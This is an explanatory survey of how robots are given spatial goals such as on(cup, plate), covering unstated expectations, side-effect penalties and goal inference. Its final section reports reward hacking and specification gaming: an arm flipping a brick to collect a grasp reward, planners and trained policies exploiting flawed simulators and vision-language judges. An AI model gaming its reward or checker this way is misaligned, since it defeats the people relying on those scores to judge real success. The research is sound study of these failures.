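People who ask for a cup on a plate expect it near the middle without saying so. A system can learn such habits from examples and use them to choose among the placements the relation allows. *StructDiffusion* (2022) did this for whole arrangements of objects it had not seen before. Given a written instruction, it generates varied placements with a diffusion model, a network that starts from random poses and refines them step by step. A second network then filters out the poor placements. This combination did significantly better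 than competing systems. According to the paper, systems that act directly on the instruction are weaker because they cannot refine poses that are nearly right.

Learning where people usually place objects recovers only part of the lost precision. Suppose people place cups around the plate's centre with a standard deviation of 2 cm in each direction. A placement sampled from that distribution is within 4 cm of the centre 86% of the time, compared with 25% for a random spot on the plate. It is within 1 cm only 12% of the time, compared with 1.6% for a random spot.

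This requires no effort from the user once somebody has collected the examples, but the examples may not reflect the user's own habits. If most of them show handles on the right, a left-handed diner will get the wrong placement by default. The goal set also stays the same, so although the robot proposes natural placements, a checker for on(cup, plate) will still accept a cup at the very edge.

### Keeping poses beneath the relations

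*Hierarchical Planning for Long-Horizon Manipulation with Geometric and Symbolic Scene Graphs* (Zhu, Tremblay and colleagues, 2020) describes each scene with two graphs. The lower graph holds the position and orientation of every object. A fixed procedure turns it into an upper graph of relations, dropping the geometry. The planner works backwards from the goal in the upper graph to find the next subgoal, and a second network uses the lower graph to work out the movement. A real robot storing kitchen items succeeded in over 70% of attempts.

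This design lets the robot act precisely, but the user can't request an exact placement because the goal exists only in the upper graph. SoFar's scene graph stores each object's position, size and named directions, with the offsets between objects on the edges. A vision-language model takes this graph as input and outputs a numerical target pose. This allows exact placement, but the model determines it for the user.

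Both systems depend on measuring the objects correctly. The 2020 system needs a pose estimator that works for each movable object. Nudging the table changes every pose in the lower graph but not the relations. SoFar's graph covers mainly the objects that the instruction concerns, and Baik and colleagues observed that SoFar sometimes chose positions off the table or inside an object missing from the graph.

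### Turning a relation into a picture

Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *SAGE*, combine the two goal formats by drawing a goal image for each relation:

1. A vision-language model reads the current scene graph from a camera image, using five relations: above, on, in, grasp and next to.
2. A language model writes a sequence of scene graphs that leads to the finished task. Each differs from the one before by a single intended change, such as the gripper grasping a block.
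3. Linear regression predicts where the boxes around the objects will be in the next picture.
4. An image editor erases the objects that have to move and pastes them in at their new positions, using reference pictures from a library.
5. A control network moves the robot until the scene matches the edited picture, and the system goes on to the next graph.

The system creates the goal image by editing the robot's current view, so the lighting and background match the scene. This avoids the mismatch that can occur when a photograph taken in the morning is used as the goal in the evening.

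The tests covered stacking blocks, putting fruit in a box, a toy barbecue and storing blocks in a drawer. SAGE completed all 40 trials that kept the order of steps from its training data, and 93 of 120 with a new order. π0, which acts directly on a written instruction, completed 8 of the 40 and none of the 120. SAGE also divides each task into stages, which by itself made a large difference in the experiments of Strohm and colleagues, so its results can't be attributed to the pictures alone. The trials with a familiar order used real pictures and those with a new order used edited ones, so comparing the two sets doesn't isolate the effect of the edited pictures' quality.

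This precision requires considerable preparation. Li and colleagues collected 30 demonstrations and 300 labelled images for each task, and linear regression was adequate because the camera didn't move and objects seldom hid one another. In SAGE, the regression also determines what "on" should look like. If the user dislikes the resulting position of the cup, rewriting the goal won't help, because the goal is already on(cup, plate).

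## What happens to the relations that users expect but do not state?

A user who asks a robot to put a cup on a plate also expects the glass to stay standing, and perhaps the spoon to end up beside the cup. Both are unstated relations, which the user expects to hold at the end but did not include in the goal on(cup, plate). An agent that plans only for the stated relation has no reason to protect the glass or move the spoon.

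### One relation out of twenty

The running example has five objects, counting the table, so "on" applies to 5 × 4 = 20 ordered pairs, such as on(spoon, glass) and on(plate, table). The goal on(cup, plate) fixes one of them. Physics rules out most combinations of the other 19, but not all. If each of the four movable objects rests on exactly one other object, and no chain of objects loops back on itself, 125 arrangements are possible, and 25 of them satisfy the goal.

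In only one of those 25 arrangements do the plate, the spoon and the glass all rest directly on the table. In another, the plate balances on the glass with the cup on top. All 25 satisfy the goal. The count considers only which objects are on which, so it treats an upright glass the same as one that has tipped over and spilled on the table.

A symbolic planner's plan has to end with the glass on the table only if the goal includes on(glass, table). The planner does assume that an action leaves every fact unchanged unless its listed effects change it. The effects of place(cup, plate) don't mention the glass, so on(glass, table) stays true in the planner's model after that action. But this assumption covers one action at a time, so another action in the same plan can still move the glass.

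For example, if the glass starts on the plate, the robot has to move it before placing the cup. It can put the glass on the table or on the floor. Both plans reach the goal in four actions, so a planner that looks for the shortest plan may return either.

The rule can also be wrong about the real robot, whose elbow may hit the glass while its hand places the cup. *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2019) connects this to the frame problem, an old difficulty in AI. A task specification has to cover what stays the same as well as what changes, but people tend to write down only the changes.

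### Meaning, survival and custom

Some unstated relations are part of the meaning of the word used to state the goal. When people say that a cup is on a plate, they normally mean that the cup is upright, that the plate carries its weight and that nobody is holding it. If someone lifts the plate, the cup should move with it. These conditions depend on what the objects are for. A cup has to be upright to hold coffee, but a fork on a plate doesn't need to be upright.

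*PROVE* (Lyu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes cases in RoboCasa365, a collection of simulated kitchen tasks, where the robot satisfied the programmed predicates for success but human judges said it had failed. In one task, a robot had to place a mug under a coffee dispenser. The program reported success because the mug was near the dispenser and the gripper had moved away, but the judges reported failure because the mug lay on its side. In another task, the program accepted a blender lid that touched the blender without covering the opening, which the judges also counted as a failure.

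Other unstated relations were true before the robot started and should still be true when it finishes. For example, the user expects the glass to be standing, as it was before. Shah and colleagues point out that people easily forget such wishes because the room already satisfies them.

Customary relations are different because they may not hold at the start, so the robot may have to create them. If the spoon is at the far end of the table, leaving it there breaks nothing but will disappoint someone who expects a laid place. Batra and colleagues note that an instruction such as "set the table for four" relies on the agent to know which objects belong on the table and where.

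A programmer can capture much of what users mean by "on" by adding upright(cup) and released(cup) to the definition of on(cup, plate) once. This doesn't work for expectations that vary by scene or household. Which objects the robot should leave as they were, such as a glass already on the table, depends on the starting scene, and where a spoon belongs depends on the household's customs. These expectations can also conflict. If the glass stands where the spoon belongs, the robot can't both leave the glass in place and follow the custom.

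### A theorem about omitted attributes

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, worked out when it is harmful to give an agent an incomplete objective. They describe the world by L numbers, called attributes, each of which measures something the user values. The model has these parts:

- The user's utility U(s) is continuous and rises whenever any attribute rises.
- A state s is feasible if C(s) ≤ 0, where C is continuous and also rises with every attribute. Resources are therefore limited, and past some point one attribute can only rise if another falls.
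- Each attribute has a lowest possible value.
- The robot's objective is continuous and rises with each of the attributes it includes, but it includes fewer than L of them. The robot keeps changing the world until it gets as close as possible to the highest feasible score.

Their first theorem is that if the world settles into a final state, every omitted attribute is at its lowest value there. Otherwise the robot could lower an omitted attribute slightly, use the freed resources to raise an included one, and improve its score.

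This may be harmless if the lowest value is tolerable. The second theorem gives the conditions under which the harm has no limit. Suppose that for every utility level u, the set

{s : C(s) ≤ 0 and U(s) ≥ u}

is compact, which means closed and bounded. Loosely, changing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or bad. Then for any incomplete objective and any level u, however low, a robot whose score converges to the highest feasible value brings the user's utility down to u or below, provided that some omitted attribute can fall far enough. The converse holds too. If the set is not compact for some u, there is an incomplete objective that the robot can pursue to the limit without this guaranteed loss.

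Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the model with a system that recommends content. Utility is the sum of four attributes (advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity and community well-being), whose squares can add up to at most 100. If the objective is the sum of only the first two, maximizing it sets each of them to about 7.07 and the others to 0, which gives a utility of 14.1. Setting all four to 5 would give 20.

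The theorem doesn't imply that a robot with the goal on(cup, plate) will smash the glass. The theorem assumes an objective that always increases with its attributes, but a yes-or-no relation can't increase further once it is true. Keeping the glass intact also needn't make it harder to place the cup. If the glass stands at the other end of the table, breaking it wouldn't help the robot.

The theorem becomes more relevant when a planner maximises the probability of the relation. Suppose one plan has a 97% chance of getting the cup onto the plate but brushes against the glass, while another goes round the glass and has a 96% chance. The planner will choose the first. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) lists the work of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell among papers that discuss limiting how hard an agent optimises. A planner that accepts any plan above 90%, as *Points2Plans* does,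 would no longer favour the plan that brushes the glass, but could still choose it.

### "Change nothing else"

The user could add an instruction to leave everything else as it was. In the model of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, this solves the problem completely. Let J be the attributes in the objective and K the omitted ones, with starting values s_K⁽⁰⁾. The robot may not change the attributes in K, and its objective is

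Ũ(s_J) = U(s_J, s_K⁽⁰⁾).

The robot's score then equals the user's utility in every state the robot can reach, so it can't raise its score by making the user worse off. But the robot needs to know which attributes are in K, and Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell expect them to be numerous and partly unknown.

The instruction to leave everything else unchanged is also hard to follow literally. Moving the cup to the plate has to make on(cup, table) false, and it may also change left_of(cup, spoon), so somebody must decide which changes are acceptable. If the glass starts in the middle of the plate, on(glass, plate) has to stay true, which may leave no room for the cup. The spoon also has to stay at the far end of the table, and a glass that had already fallen over has to stay on its side.

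A requirement that unrelated objects stay unchanged can cover the whole task or only its end. The simple version of Batra and colleagues' "do no harm" test compares only the positions of unrelated objects before and after the task, so a robot that cracks the glass by dropping it and then puts it back would pass. They suggest that a test could also limit the forces or accelerations on objects, which would detect the fall. A simulator can measure these directly, but a robot in a real kitchen would need sensors on or near the glass.

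### A penalty for each change

A penalty is more flexible, because the robot may change other relations if the goal is worth it. The score could be

10 · g(s) − λ · n(s),

where g is 1 if the cup is on the plate and 0 otherwise, n is the number of other relations that have changed, and λ is the penalty for each.

Suppose again that the glass starts on the plate. Moving it to the table makes on(glass, plate) false and on(glass, table) true, which is two changes. Throwing it on the floor also changes two relations, so it receives the same penalty, even if the glass breaks. The penalty distinguishes the two actions only if the robot's vocabulary includes a predicate such as intact(glass). Fetching the spoon adds to the penalty and brings no reward, so the robot has a reason not to follow the custom.

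The choice of λ also depends on the vocabulary. If the vocabulary includes left-right and front-back order, carrying one object across a table with ten objects can reverse both orders between it and the other nine, which makes 18 changes. With λ = 1, the penalty for these changes exceeds the reward for reaching the goal, so the robot does nothing.

Shah and colleagues tried penalizing a robot for the distance between the scene's current features and its starting features. In one simple simulated room, a toy train ran along a track while the robot walked to a door. The robot immediately broke the train, because a broken train's location no longer changes.

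The experiments also included relative reachability, an earlier method that penalises the robot for making states harder to reach than if it had done nothing. The penalty for moving a glass is small because the robot can move it back, while the penalty for breaking it is large. With this method, the robot left the train intact. However, the penalty applies to every irreversible change, including wanted ones. If the user asks for sliced bread, the method penalises the robot for slicing the loaf because nobody can put it back together.

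### Inferring wishes from the room

Shah and colleagues propose inferring what people want from the present state of the room, which partly reflects their preferences because they have been acting in it. If several fragile vases stand unbroken along a path that people use, those people probably took care not to knock them over.

Their method considers possible reward functions θ, which specify how much the person values each feature of the room. For each one, it calculates how likely a person with those values would have been to leave the room in its present state s₀:

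p(s₀ | θ) = Σ p(τ | θ),

where the sum covers all the sequences of past states and actions τ that end in s₀. It selects the θ that makes this probability highest, then adds the stated goal with a weight λ:

θ_final = θ_inferred + λ · θ_stated.

A simplified calculation shows how strongly a standing glass suggests that people care about keeping it upright. Suppose people who don't care about a glass on the breakfast table have a 5% chance of knocking it over each day, and people who do care have a 1% chance. After ten days, the glass is still standing with probability 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60 if they don't care and 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.90 if they do. One standing glass is therefore only 1.5 times as likely if people care. Five standing glasses are about 8 times as likely, if each glass stands or falls independently of the others.

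Shah and colleagues compared their method with the two penalties and with a robot that followed only the stated goal.

| Test | Stated goal only | Penalty on changed features | Relative reachability | Inference from the room |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walk to a door without breaking a vase on the way | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| The same, with a moving toy train | Fails | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds |
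| Pick apples, without being told to | Fails | Fails | Fails | Succeeds |
| Go to a door and keep a train supplied with batteries, without being told about the train | Fails | Fails | Fails | Succeeds |
| Avoid a vase that the person never came near | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds | Fails |

In the apple test, the basket was empty when the person began and held two apples when the robot arrived, so the method inferred that the person wanted apples in it. Neither penalty can produce this behaviour, because both only discourage changes.

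The vase in the last test was also unbroken, but the person's route had never passed it, so this was not evidence that the person had taken care to avoid breaking it. This failure occurred when the robot knew where the person had started. When the robot is unsure of the starting point, the method also considers routes on which the person could have broken the vase.

The method could protect the glass on the breakfast table if people eat there every day. It could also learn that the spoon goes beside the cup if three other place settings are already laid that way. A bare table before breakfast would give it no evidence of this.

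The robot can draw wrong conclusions from the room, too. In the battery test, the method also inferred that the person disliked batteries, because this explained the missing battery almost as well as a wish to keep the train running. Similarly, dirty glasses might be in the sink because someone wants them there or because nobody has washed them yet.

The method needed hand-written features and an exact model of how actions change the room. *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past* (Lindner, Shah and colleagues, 2021) used learned networks to describe states and to infer the actions that led to them. Given a single state, its agent could reproduce a particular skill in the MuJoCo physics simulator. That state came from an agent that performed the skill optimally, whereas the state of a kitchen table reflects the habits and lapses of everyone who uses it.

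### Asking before moving something

A robot that can't infer what the user wants can ask. As with relations read from a photograph, it needs to ask only when the answer could change what it does. If the glass is on the plate and every plan has to move it, the robot only needs to ask, "May I put the glass on the table?"

If the user says no, the robot can look for the next-best plan, such as using another plate, and ask about that. It can ask only about changes it predicts, so a robot with no predicate for whether a glass is full won't ask before tipping it.

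Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell analysed a related arrangement in which the user checks the state of the world at regular intervals and can revise the objective or switch the robot off. Without further assumptions, the safest policy is to switch the robot off at once, because it might do great damage to an attribute the objective omits for a tiny gain in its score.

The results are better if the robot lowers an omitted attribute only when it uses the freed resources for its objective. If the objective contains the attributes that currently matter most to the user, and the robot changes the world slowly enough between reviews, the user's utility is certain to rise in each period until the leading attributes matter equally. If the robot instead holds all omitted attributes constant between reviews, and the user chooses suitable attributes each time, the process converges to the best feasible state.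 These guarantees also require diminishing returns and a user who always knows what currently matters most. For the breakfast table, they support having the robot check in before it moves each object, rather than only at the end.

### Having a language model complete the goal

A language model's training text describes many breakfast tables, so the model could suggest where the spoon goes even if nothing in the room indicates it. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) tested a closely related ability in *Embodied Agent Interface*. They gave 18 language models an instruction and a symbolic description of the starting scene, and asked them to write the goal. The tasks came from BEHAVIOR and VirtualHome, another household simulator.

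For the task "serve a meal", every model wrote that the chicken should be on top of the table, but the correct goal puts it on a plate. Li and colleagues attribute the mistake to everyday speech, in which people say "put the chicken on the table" and leave out the plate. For "cleaning sneakers", every model omitted the relation that the shoe should be on the floor.

The models also added conditions that did not belong in the goal. For the task "Drink", GPT-4o required the freezer to be open at the end, although opening it was only a step toward getting a drink. A robot following this goal would have to leave the freezer open, against the user's unstated expectation that it be closed.

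For five of the models, the table shows how many of the correct object states (such as "not stained") and relations each one included. The last column shows what share of each model's relations were correct.

| Model | Object states included, BEHAVIOR | Relations included, BEHAVIOR | Relations included, VirtualHome | Written relations that were correct, VirtualHome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 94.8% | 82.7% | 62.4% | 44.9% |
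| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 94.8% | 81.3% | 63.8% | 31.1% |
| GPT-4o | 94.8% | 78.5% | 43.6% | 31.5% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 92.8% | 76.7% | 7.2% | 42.0% |
| Llama 3 70B | 95.4% | 73.3% | 37.5% | 22.6% |

In BEHAVIOR, all five models omitted more relations than object states. In VirtualHome, more than half of the relations they wrote were wrong, so encouraging them to write more would not be a good remedy. The percentages don't separate relations mentioned in the instruction from unstated ones, so the chicken and shoe examples are more direct evidence about unstated relations. Somebody also chose which goals count as correct, and a user might prefer different ones, such as clean sneakers on a rack.

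All these models date from 2024. Lei and Liang (2026), in *Generate-then-Rank*, trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on 274 examples from the same VirtualHome tasks and tested it on 68 examples from kinds of task not used in training. After training, its F1 score was 0.880 for object states but only 0.606 for relations.

The model then wrote up to nine goals for each task and learned to rank them. For the task "wash dishes with dishwasher", its first goal left out the dish soap. That goal is well formed, so a planner could carry it out without error and wash the dishes without soap. Another candidate included the soap, and the ranking selected it. Across all the test tasks, ranking raised the F1 score for relations from 0.606 to 0.642.

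Better ranking can't recover every omission. With an earlier version of the ranker, the selected relations were right in 38 of the 68 tasks. The model had written a better candidate in 19 of the other tasks, but not in the remaining 11. Even when Lei and Liang used the correct answers to pick the best candidate for each task, the score for relations was only 0.752. Adding general knowledge about objects and their possible relations lowered the score to 0.338 and 0.468 in two versions of the trained model. The researchers had inspected the 68 tasks repeatedly and trained each system only once, so the gain from 0.606 to 0.642 may be partly chance.

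### Using a picture to write the conditions

PROVE also has a model fill in missing conditions, but it checks them against the scene and uses a generated goal image to make them more precise. It judges attempts after they have finished, in these steps:

1. A vision-language model, Qwen3-VL-8B, writes conditions for success from the instruction alone.
2. It revises them using a picture of the starting scene and one of the object to be handled.
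3. An image generator edits the starting scene to show the expected result, and the vision-language model uses this picture to refine the conditions again.
4. The model checks the final conditions against 18 images of the real outcome, taken by three cameras over the last second. It no longer has the generated picture, and every condition needs positive evidence.

Lyu and colleagues compared its judgements with human labels for 6,500 attempts at 65 kitchen actions.

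| Judge | Failures accepted | Successes rejected | Agreement with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programmed predicates | 22.3% | 37.2% | 69.1% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol, judging directly | 14.5% | 13.4% | 86.1% |
| Conditions from the instruction | 17.0% | 17.8% | 82.5% |
| Also the starting scene and object | 18.0% | 7.8% | 87.9% |
| Also the generated goal image (PROVE) | 5.8% | 1.2% | 96.8% |
| PROVE, with the goal image shown during the final check too | 13.3% | 6.9% | 90.4% |

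When given only the instruction, the model added requirements that weren't part of the task. For example, if the task was to put an object in a cabinet, it might require the door to be closed even though the door had been open from the start. Adding the starting scene removed many of these requirements, so the model rejected fewer successes. The generated picture mainly helped the model reject failures, because it showed where and how the object should end up.

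PROVE's agreement with people is about as high as is useful, since a second person who relabelled 1,000 of the attempts agreed with the first on 95.4%. The additional steps also helped a stronger model, GPT-6.1 Sol, which reached 96.9% with them.

How capable robots appear depends heavily on how success is judged. Four robot control systems succeeded in 53% to 87% of attempts according to the programmed predicates, but in only 40% to 46% according to PROVE. When the two judgements differed, people who didn't know which was which agreed with PROVE in 95% of 8,677 cases.

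Stricter conditions can improve behaviour too. Lyu and colleagues trained a smaller, faster judge to imitate PROVE and used it to reward a robot policy for 15 actions. This training raised the policy's success rate from 50.2% to 56.6%, compared with 52.0% when the reward came from the programmed predicates. They measured success with PROVE, so the comparison somewhat favours the judge trained to imitate it.

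Most of the published examples concern the object the robot handles, such as a mug, a lid or a door. The results are good evidence that a model can determine what "under the dispenser" or "on the plate" means in a particular kitchen. They are weaker evidence on whether it would detect that the robot had knocked over a glass at the other end of the counter.

### Does a goal image include the expectations for free?

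A photograph of a properly laid table shows the cup upright on the plate, the glass standing and the spoon beside the cup. The user doesn't have to think of any of these relations, which is an advantage over a written goal. But the photograph also shows accidental relations, such as the glass being behind the cup, and doesn't distinguish them from the expected ones.

In PROVE, the picture raised agreement with people from 87.9% to 96.8% when the model used it to write conditions, but lowered agreement from 96.8% to 90.4% when the model could also see the picture while judging. Lyu and colleagues think the model then penalised valid alternatives because the picture shows only one of many acceptable outcomes. A user's own photograph might do less harm, because generated pictures can also contain errors such as impossible contacts. No robot in the study received the picture as its goal, so the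 results don't show how well robots given goal images respect unstated relations.

Even a perfect photograph leaves out expectations about what the camera can't see, such as an opaque cup being empty or the back of the glass having no crack.

Other expectations concern how the scene came about. In one attempt at a RoboCasa365 task to lower the heat under a kettle, the robot turned the knob up, but the knob was still within the low range, so the programmed check accepted the result. A picture of the finished scene would also show the knob in the low range, and only a comparison with the start reveals the mistake. Similarly, if the clean spoon from the drawer looks the same as the one that fell on the floor, a photograph of the breakfast table can't show which one the robot should use.

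## Can an agent satisfy a relation without doing what was meant?

There are two ways an agent can be scored as satisfying a relation without doing what was meant. The formal definition may be looser than the word, so that it covers scenes no user would call "stacked" or "on". Or the definition may be sound, but the predicate checker accepts a scene in which the relation is false. Planning and training make both problems worse because they search through many outcomes and keep the ones that score best.

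### The overturned brick

In *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation*, Popov, Heess and colleagues (2017) trained a simulated arm to pick up a Lego brick and stack it on another. When they rewarded only the finished stack, the agent learned nothing, because random movements practically never produced one. So they added smaller rewards for earlier steps, giving 0.125 for reaching the brick and 0.25 for grasping it, compared with 1 for stacking it. They counted the brick as grasped if it was at least 3 cm above the table, which they believed was possible only if the arm was holding it.

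In one version, the program mistakenly measured the brick's height at its underside. The agent turned the brick over, raising the underside far enough to collect the grasping reward without holding anything. DeepMind (2020) later described the reward as if it grew with the height of the underside, but Krakovna corrected this in a reply to a reader in *Specification gaming*. The reward was a fixed amount for any height above 3 cm, so the agent had no reason to do the harder job of stacking the overturned brick on the other one.

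The fault lay in the loose intermediate condition, which Popov and colleagues had added to guide the agent, and not in the test for a finished stack. Such conditions are much like the subgoals and partial credit that help agents plan towards relations. Another of their intermediate rewards also backfired. The agent held on to the brick because stacking it meant losing the grasping reward before the stacking reward began.

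A programmer could try to turn the height condition into a definition of on(red, blue) by adding a predicate for each loophole. Krakovna suggests the first two predicates below, and the rest follow the same pattern. Each row also includes the conditions above it.

| Added predicate | What it blocks | What still passes |
|---|---|---|
| The red brick's top is above its underside | Turning the brick over | Holding the brick in the air |
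| Its underside is directly over the blue brick's top | Holding it somewhere else | Holding it above the blue brick |
| The two bricks touch | Hovering | Pressing the red brick down and never letting go |
| The gripper touches neither brick | Never letting go | A brick that slides off a moment later |
| All of this stays true for two seconds | A brick that slides off | A crooked brick that has not clicked into place |

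The remaining loopholes are less serious, and a user who only wants a tower may not mind the last one. But the definition now has six conditions, and a checker that misjudges any one of them will reject a good stack.

Popov and colleagues also trained an agent without the intermediate rewards, by starting each episode partway through a successful attempt by an agent they had already trained. With only the reward for a finished stack, the new agent learned the task within a million time steps. The guidance came from the starting scenes, so it gave the agent no easier condition to satisfy. However, this method requires a trained agent or a person who can demonstrate the task.

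A symbolic planner could have discovered the trick only if a programmer had given it an operator for turning bricks over, but an agent that tries arbitrary arm movements can find it without one.

### How a planner finds a checker's mistakes

Now suppose the definition of on(cup, plate) is sound, but the checker wrongly accepts 1% of failures. A robot that considers a single failing plan has a 1% chance of being misled. If a planner considers 300 plans that all fail, and the errors are independent, the probability that the checker accepts at least one is

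1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95.

On average, the checker wrongly accepts three of the 300 failures, and the planner ranks those three above the other 297. To cut the risk of accepting at least one failure from 95% to 5%, the checker could wrongly accept only about one failure in 5,800.

How often a planner picks a bad plan depends on how many plans work. Suppose 3 of 300 plans work, and the checker accepts 95% of working plans and 1% of failing ones. It then accepts about 2.9 working plans and 3.0 failing ones, so a planner that picks any accepted plan is wrong about half the time. If 30 plans work, it is wrong about 9% of the time. False successes are therefore most likely on hard tasks, where few plans work.

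Similar plans tend to share errors, as repeated checks from a fixed camera do, which lowers the 95% figure. But the cross-entropy method refits to its best candidates, so once it has found a false success, it samples more plans like it.

*Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking* (Khattar, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect by deliberately adding errors to a simulator. A robot policy proposed up to 75 short sequences of actions, the simulator predicted the result of each, and a program scored the predictions for safety and for progress towards goal conditions such as an apple on a plate. The researchers either added noise of about 10 cm to the predicted object positions or made the simulated arm respond too weakly or too strongly.

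In a task that required placing a frying pan, the predicted score of the chosen action rose from 0.119 with 5 candidate actions to 0.196 with 75, while its true score fell from 0.004 to −0.001. The robot almost never completed the task, although it always did with an accurate simulator and 75 candidates. Khattar and colleagues picked this example because the effect was strong. Over all 60 cases, increasing the number of candidates from 1 to 75 still helped slightly.

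| Predictions used to choose the action | Completed safely, 1 → 75 candidates | Broke a safety rule, 1 → 75 candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 43.8% → 49.8% | 10.3% → 4.5% |
| Corrupted | 43.8% → 47.0% | 10.3% → 9.1% |

The corrupted simulator kept about half of the gain in safe completion but only a fifth of the reduction in safety violations. Under a stricter safety rule, the program refused every action that it predicted to be unsafe, but the number of unsafe actions it chose still rose from 95 with 5 candidates to 161 with 75. These errors were in the prediction, but the planner selects for errors in a visual checker in the same way.

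Bakshi and Bose (2026), in *Goodhart in the Planner*, worked out how much a planner can rely on an imperfect score. Let Ĵ be the predicted score of a plan, J its true value in the same units, and σ the standard deviation of the error Ĵ − J across the candidates. If the planner takes the best-scoring of N plans, the most it can guarantee to gain over an average candidate is

max Ĵ − mean Ĵ − σ√(N − 1).

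If the scores follow a bell curve, the best one lies at most about √(2 ln N) standard deviations above the mean, a factor that grows much more slowly than √(N − 1). With 30 candidates, the two factors are 2.6 and 5.4, so the planner can guarantee a gain only if σ is less than about half the spread of the scores. With 300 candidates, they are 3.4 and 17.3, and σ must be less than about a fifth of the spread. These limits assume the worst case, and ordinary errors will usually do less harm.

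In Bakshi and Bose's simulated drawer task, the planner started from a policy that opened the drawer in 10 of 10 runs, and it scored plans with a network trained on 300 human comparisons of short clips. A gentle search, which stayed close to the original policy, opened the drawer in all 20 runs, but every harder search with a sufficiently low temperature setting left it shut in all 20. Across their tasks, such networks matched 75% to 97% of the labels they had not seen in training, so a normal accuracy test did little to reveal the problem.

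More search can reduce error. In *Scaling Verification Can Be More Effective than Scaling Policy Learning* (2026), the error of the chosen action fell by 11% when candidates increased from 1 to 16. *RoboMonkey* (2025) reports a 21% reduction with 64 candidates, whereas a competing scorer, V-GPS, began to choose worse actions with more than 8 candidates. These figures measure the distance to a recorded correct action, not how often the robot completed the task.

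### Training against a vision-language judge

Reinforcement learning repeats whatever earned a reward, so it also reinforces behavior that a judge rewarded by mistake. In many recent systems, the judge is a vision-language model that scores a video or image of the attempt. *RoboReward* (2026) reports that Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a model built for robotics, gave full marks to a robot that was holding a toy monkey above a towel and had not clearly placed it there.

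Schroeder, Weng and colleagues (*SOLE-R1*, 2026) trained robots from scratch on 40 tasks, using a model's estimate of progress as the only reward. The robots reached a 50% success rate on only 7 tasks with GPT-5 as the judge, and on 5 with Gemini. They had mostly found behaviour that the judge rated highly but that did not solve the task. The judges missed brief events, guessed when the view was incomplete, and gave credit when objects were close to the right place or lined up with it. *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026) reports the same outcome in a nut-assembly task, where the agent's predicted reward kept rising but the agent never succeeded.

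SOLE-R1, Schroeder and colleagues' own judge, led to 50% success on 24 tasks. Its training data included failed and partly reversed attempts. When the researchers trained it only on expert videos, robots exploited its errors much more often because it overrated scenes that merely looked close to the goal.

A rising success rate can hide the fact that a robot is also doing the wrong task more often. In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated robot to open the middle one of several drawers, using rewards from a visual judge called Robometer. Success rose from 17% to 27%, but the share of attempts in which the robot failed and opened the upper drawer instead rose from 14% to 25%. When the reward came from the simulator's true measure of task completion, success rose by 14 percentage points and wrong-drawer failures hardly changed.

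Robometer did not prefer the wrong drawer. Its average score was 0.64 for successes, 0.61 for wrong-drawer failures and 0.32 for all attempts, since most failures achieved very little. Luo and colleagues explain the result with a standard formula for training that keeps a policy close to its starting point. An attempt τ with reward r becomes more or less frequent according to

π(τ) ∝ π₀(τ) e^(r(τ)/β),

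where π₀ is the original policy, and a smaller β means stronger training. Suppose β is 0.5 and every attempt gets the average score of its group. Successes then rise from 17% to 30% and wrong-drawer failures from 14% to 23%, both at the expense of the attempts that achieved little. This is close to what happened.

The effect was larger in a task with a red cube to stack and a similar cube beside it. In one arrangement, training raised the share of attempts that stacked the wrong cube from 20% to 69%. In a drawer task on a real robot, wrong-drawer failures rose from 8% to 24% of trials. The goal named the correct object each time, but the judge could not reliably identify the named object, so a more precise relation would not have helped.

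### More views, more judges and touch

Requiring a second checker to approve each plan reduces false successes only to the extent that the two checkers make different mistakes. Suppose each checker accepts 1% of failing plans. With one checker, the chance of accepting at least one of 300 failing plans is 95%. Adding a second checker lowers this to 3% if their errors are independent, but only to 78% if half of each checker's errors are shared.

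Current judges share many of their errors. *FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026) tested 13 judges on 2,197 recorded robot attempts. They tended to assume success when the evidence was ambiguous. The two best judges were both wrong on 27% of the attempts that at least one of them misjudged, about twice the share expected if their errors were independent. A majority vote among the three best judges raised balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy on successes and on failures, only from 0.76 to 0.78.

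With a single judge, cropping the video to the region that shows the outcome gave a similar gain, from 0.77 to 0.80. Longer reasoning did not reduce the bias towards success.

Several camera views should help with hidden contacts. In *RMTL* (2026), six cameras recorded the same moment, and the judge's scores for the six images differed substantially. The system uses the average score as the reward, which fluctuates less than any one camera's score, but this doesn't show how many false successes averaging prevents. Extra views also help little when the judge confuses two drawers, since it may confuse them from every angle.

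A stricter threshold takes less effort. The judge model in *VLAW* (2026) labeled too many failed attempts as successes when it gave only a yes or no answer, so the system counts an attempt as successful only if the model gives "yes" a probability above 0.8. This substantially reduced false successes. A planner can still find the rare failures that score above 0.8, and a stricter threshold normally rejects more real successes.

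Planners also don't have to take the top-scoring candidate every time. Khattar and colleagues chose at random among the 75 candidates, with higher-scoring ones more likely to be picked. At the best settings, safe completion rose from about 48% to between 52% and 53% when the simulated arm responded too strongly or too weakly, but only from 44.5% to 45.8% with noisy object positions. Bakshi and Bose got the largest improvement by having the planner's own trajectories labelled and training the scorer on them, which corrects its scores for the plans the planner favours.

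Checking over time would catch a cup that slides off the plate after a second, but not a shadow that looks like contact throughout. Touch is more promising for that case. When a gripper lets go of a cup, a force sensor in the wrist can detect that something else now carries its weight, though not whether it is the plate or the table. No judge in FailBench scored above 0.60 on assembly tasks that depend on contact, where guessing would give 0.50. Some of the recordings include force or sound, but Navasardyan and colleagues tested only vision, so the benefit of these signals remains unmeasured.

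### What would a goal image prevent?

A photograph of the finished stack would have ruled out the overturned brick, because the brick's studs would not be on top as they are in the photograph. If the photograph showed only the middle drawer open, an open upper drawer would also be a mismatch. The user wouldn't have to foresee either mistake. A system that reads only one relation from the photograph loses these advantages of matching the whole scene.

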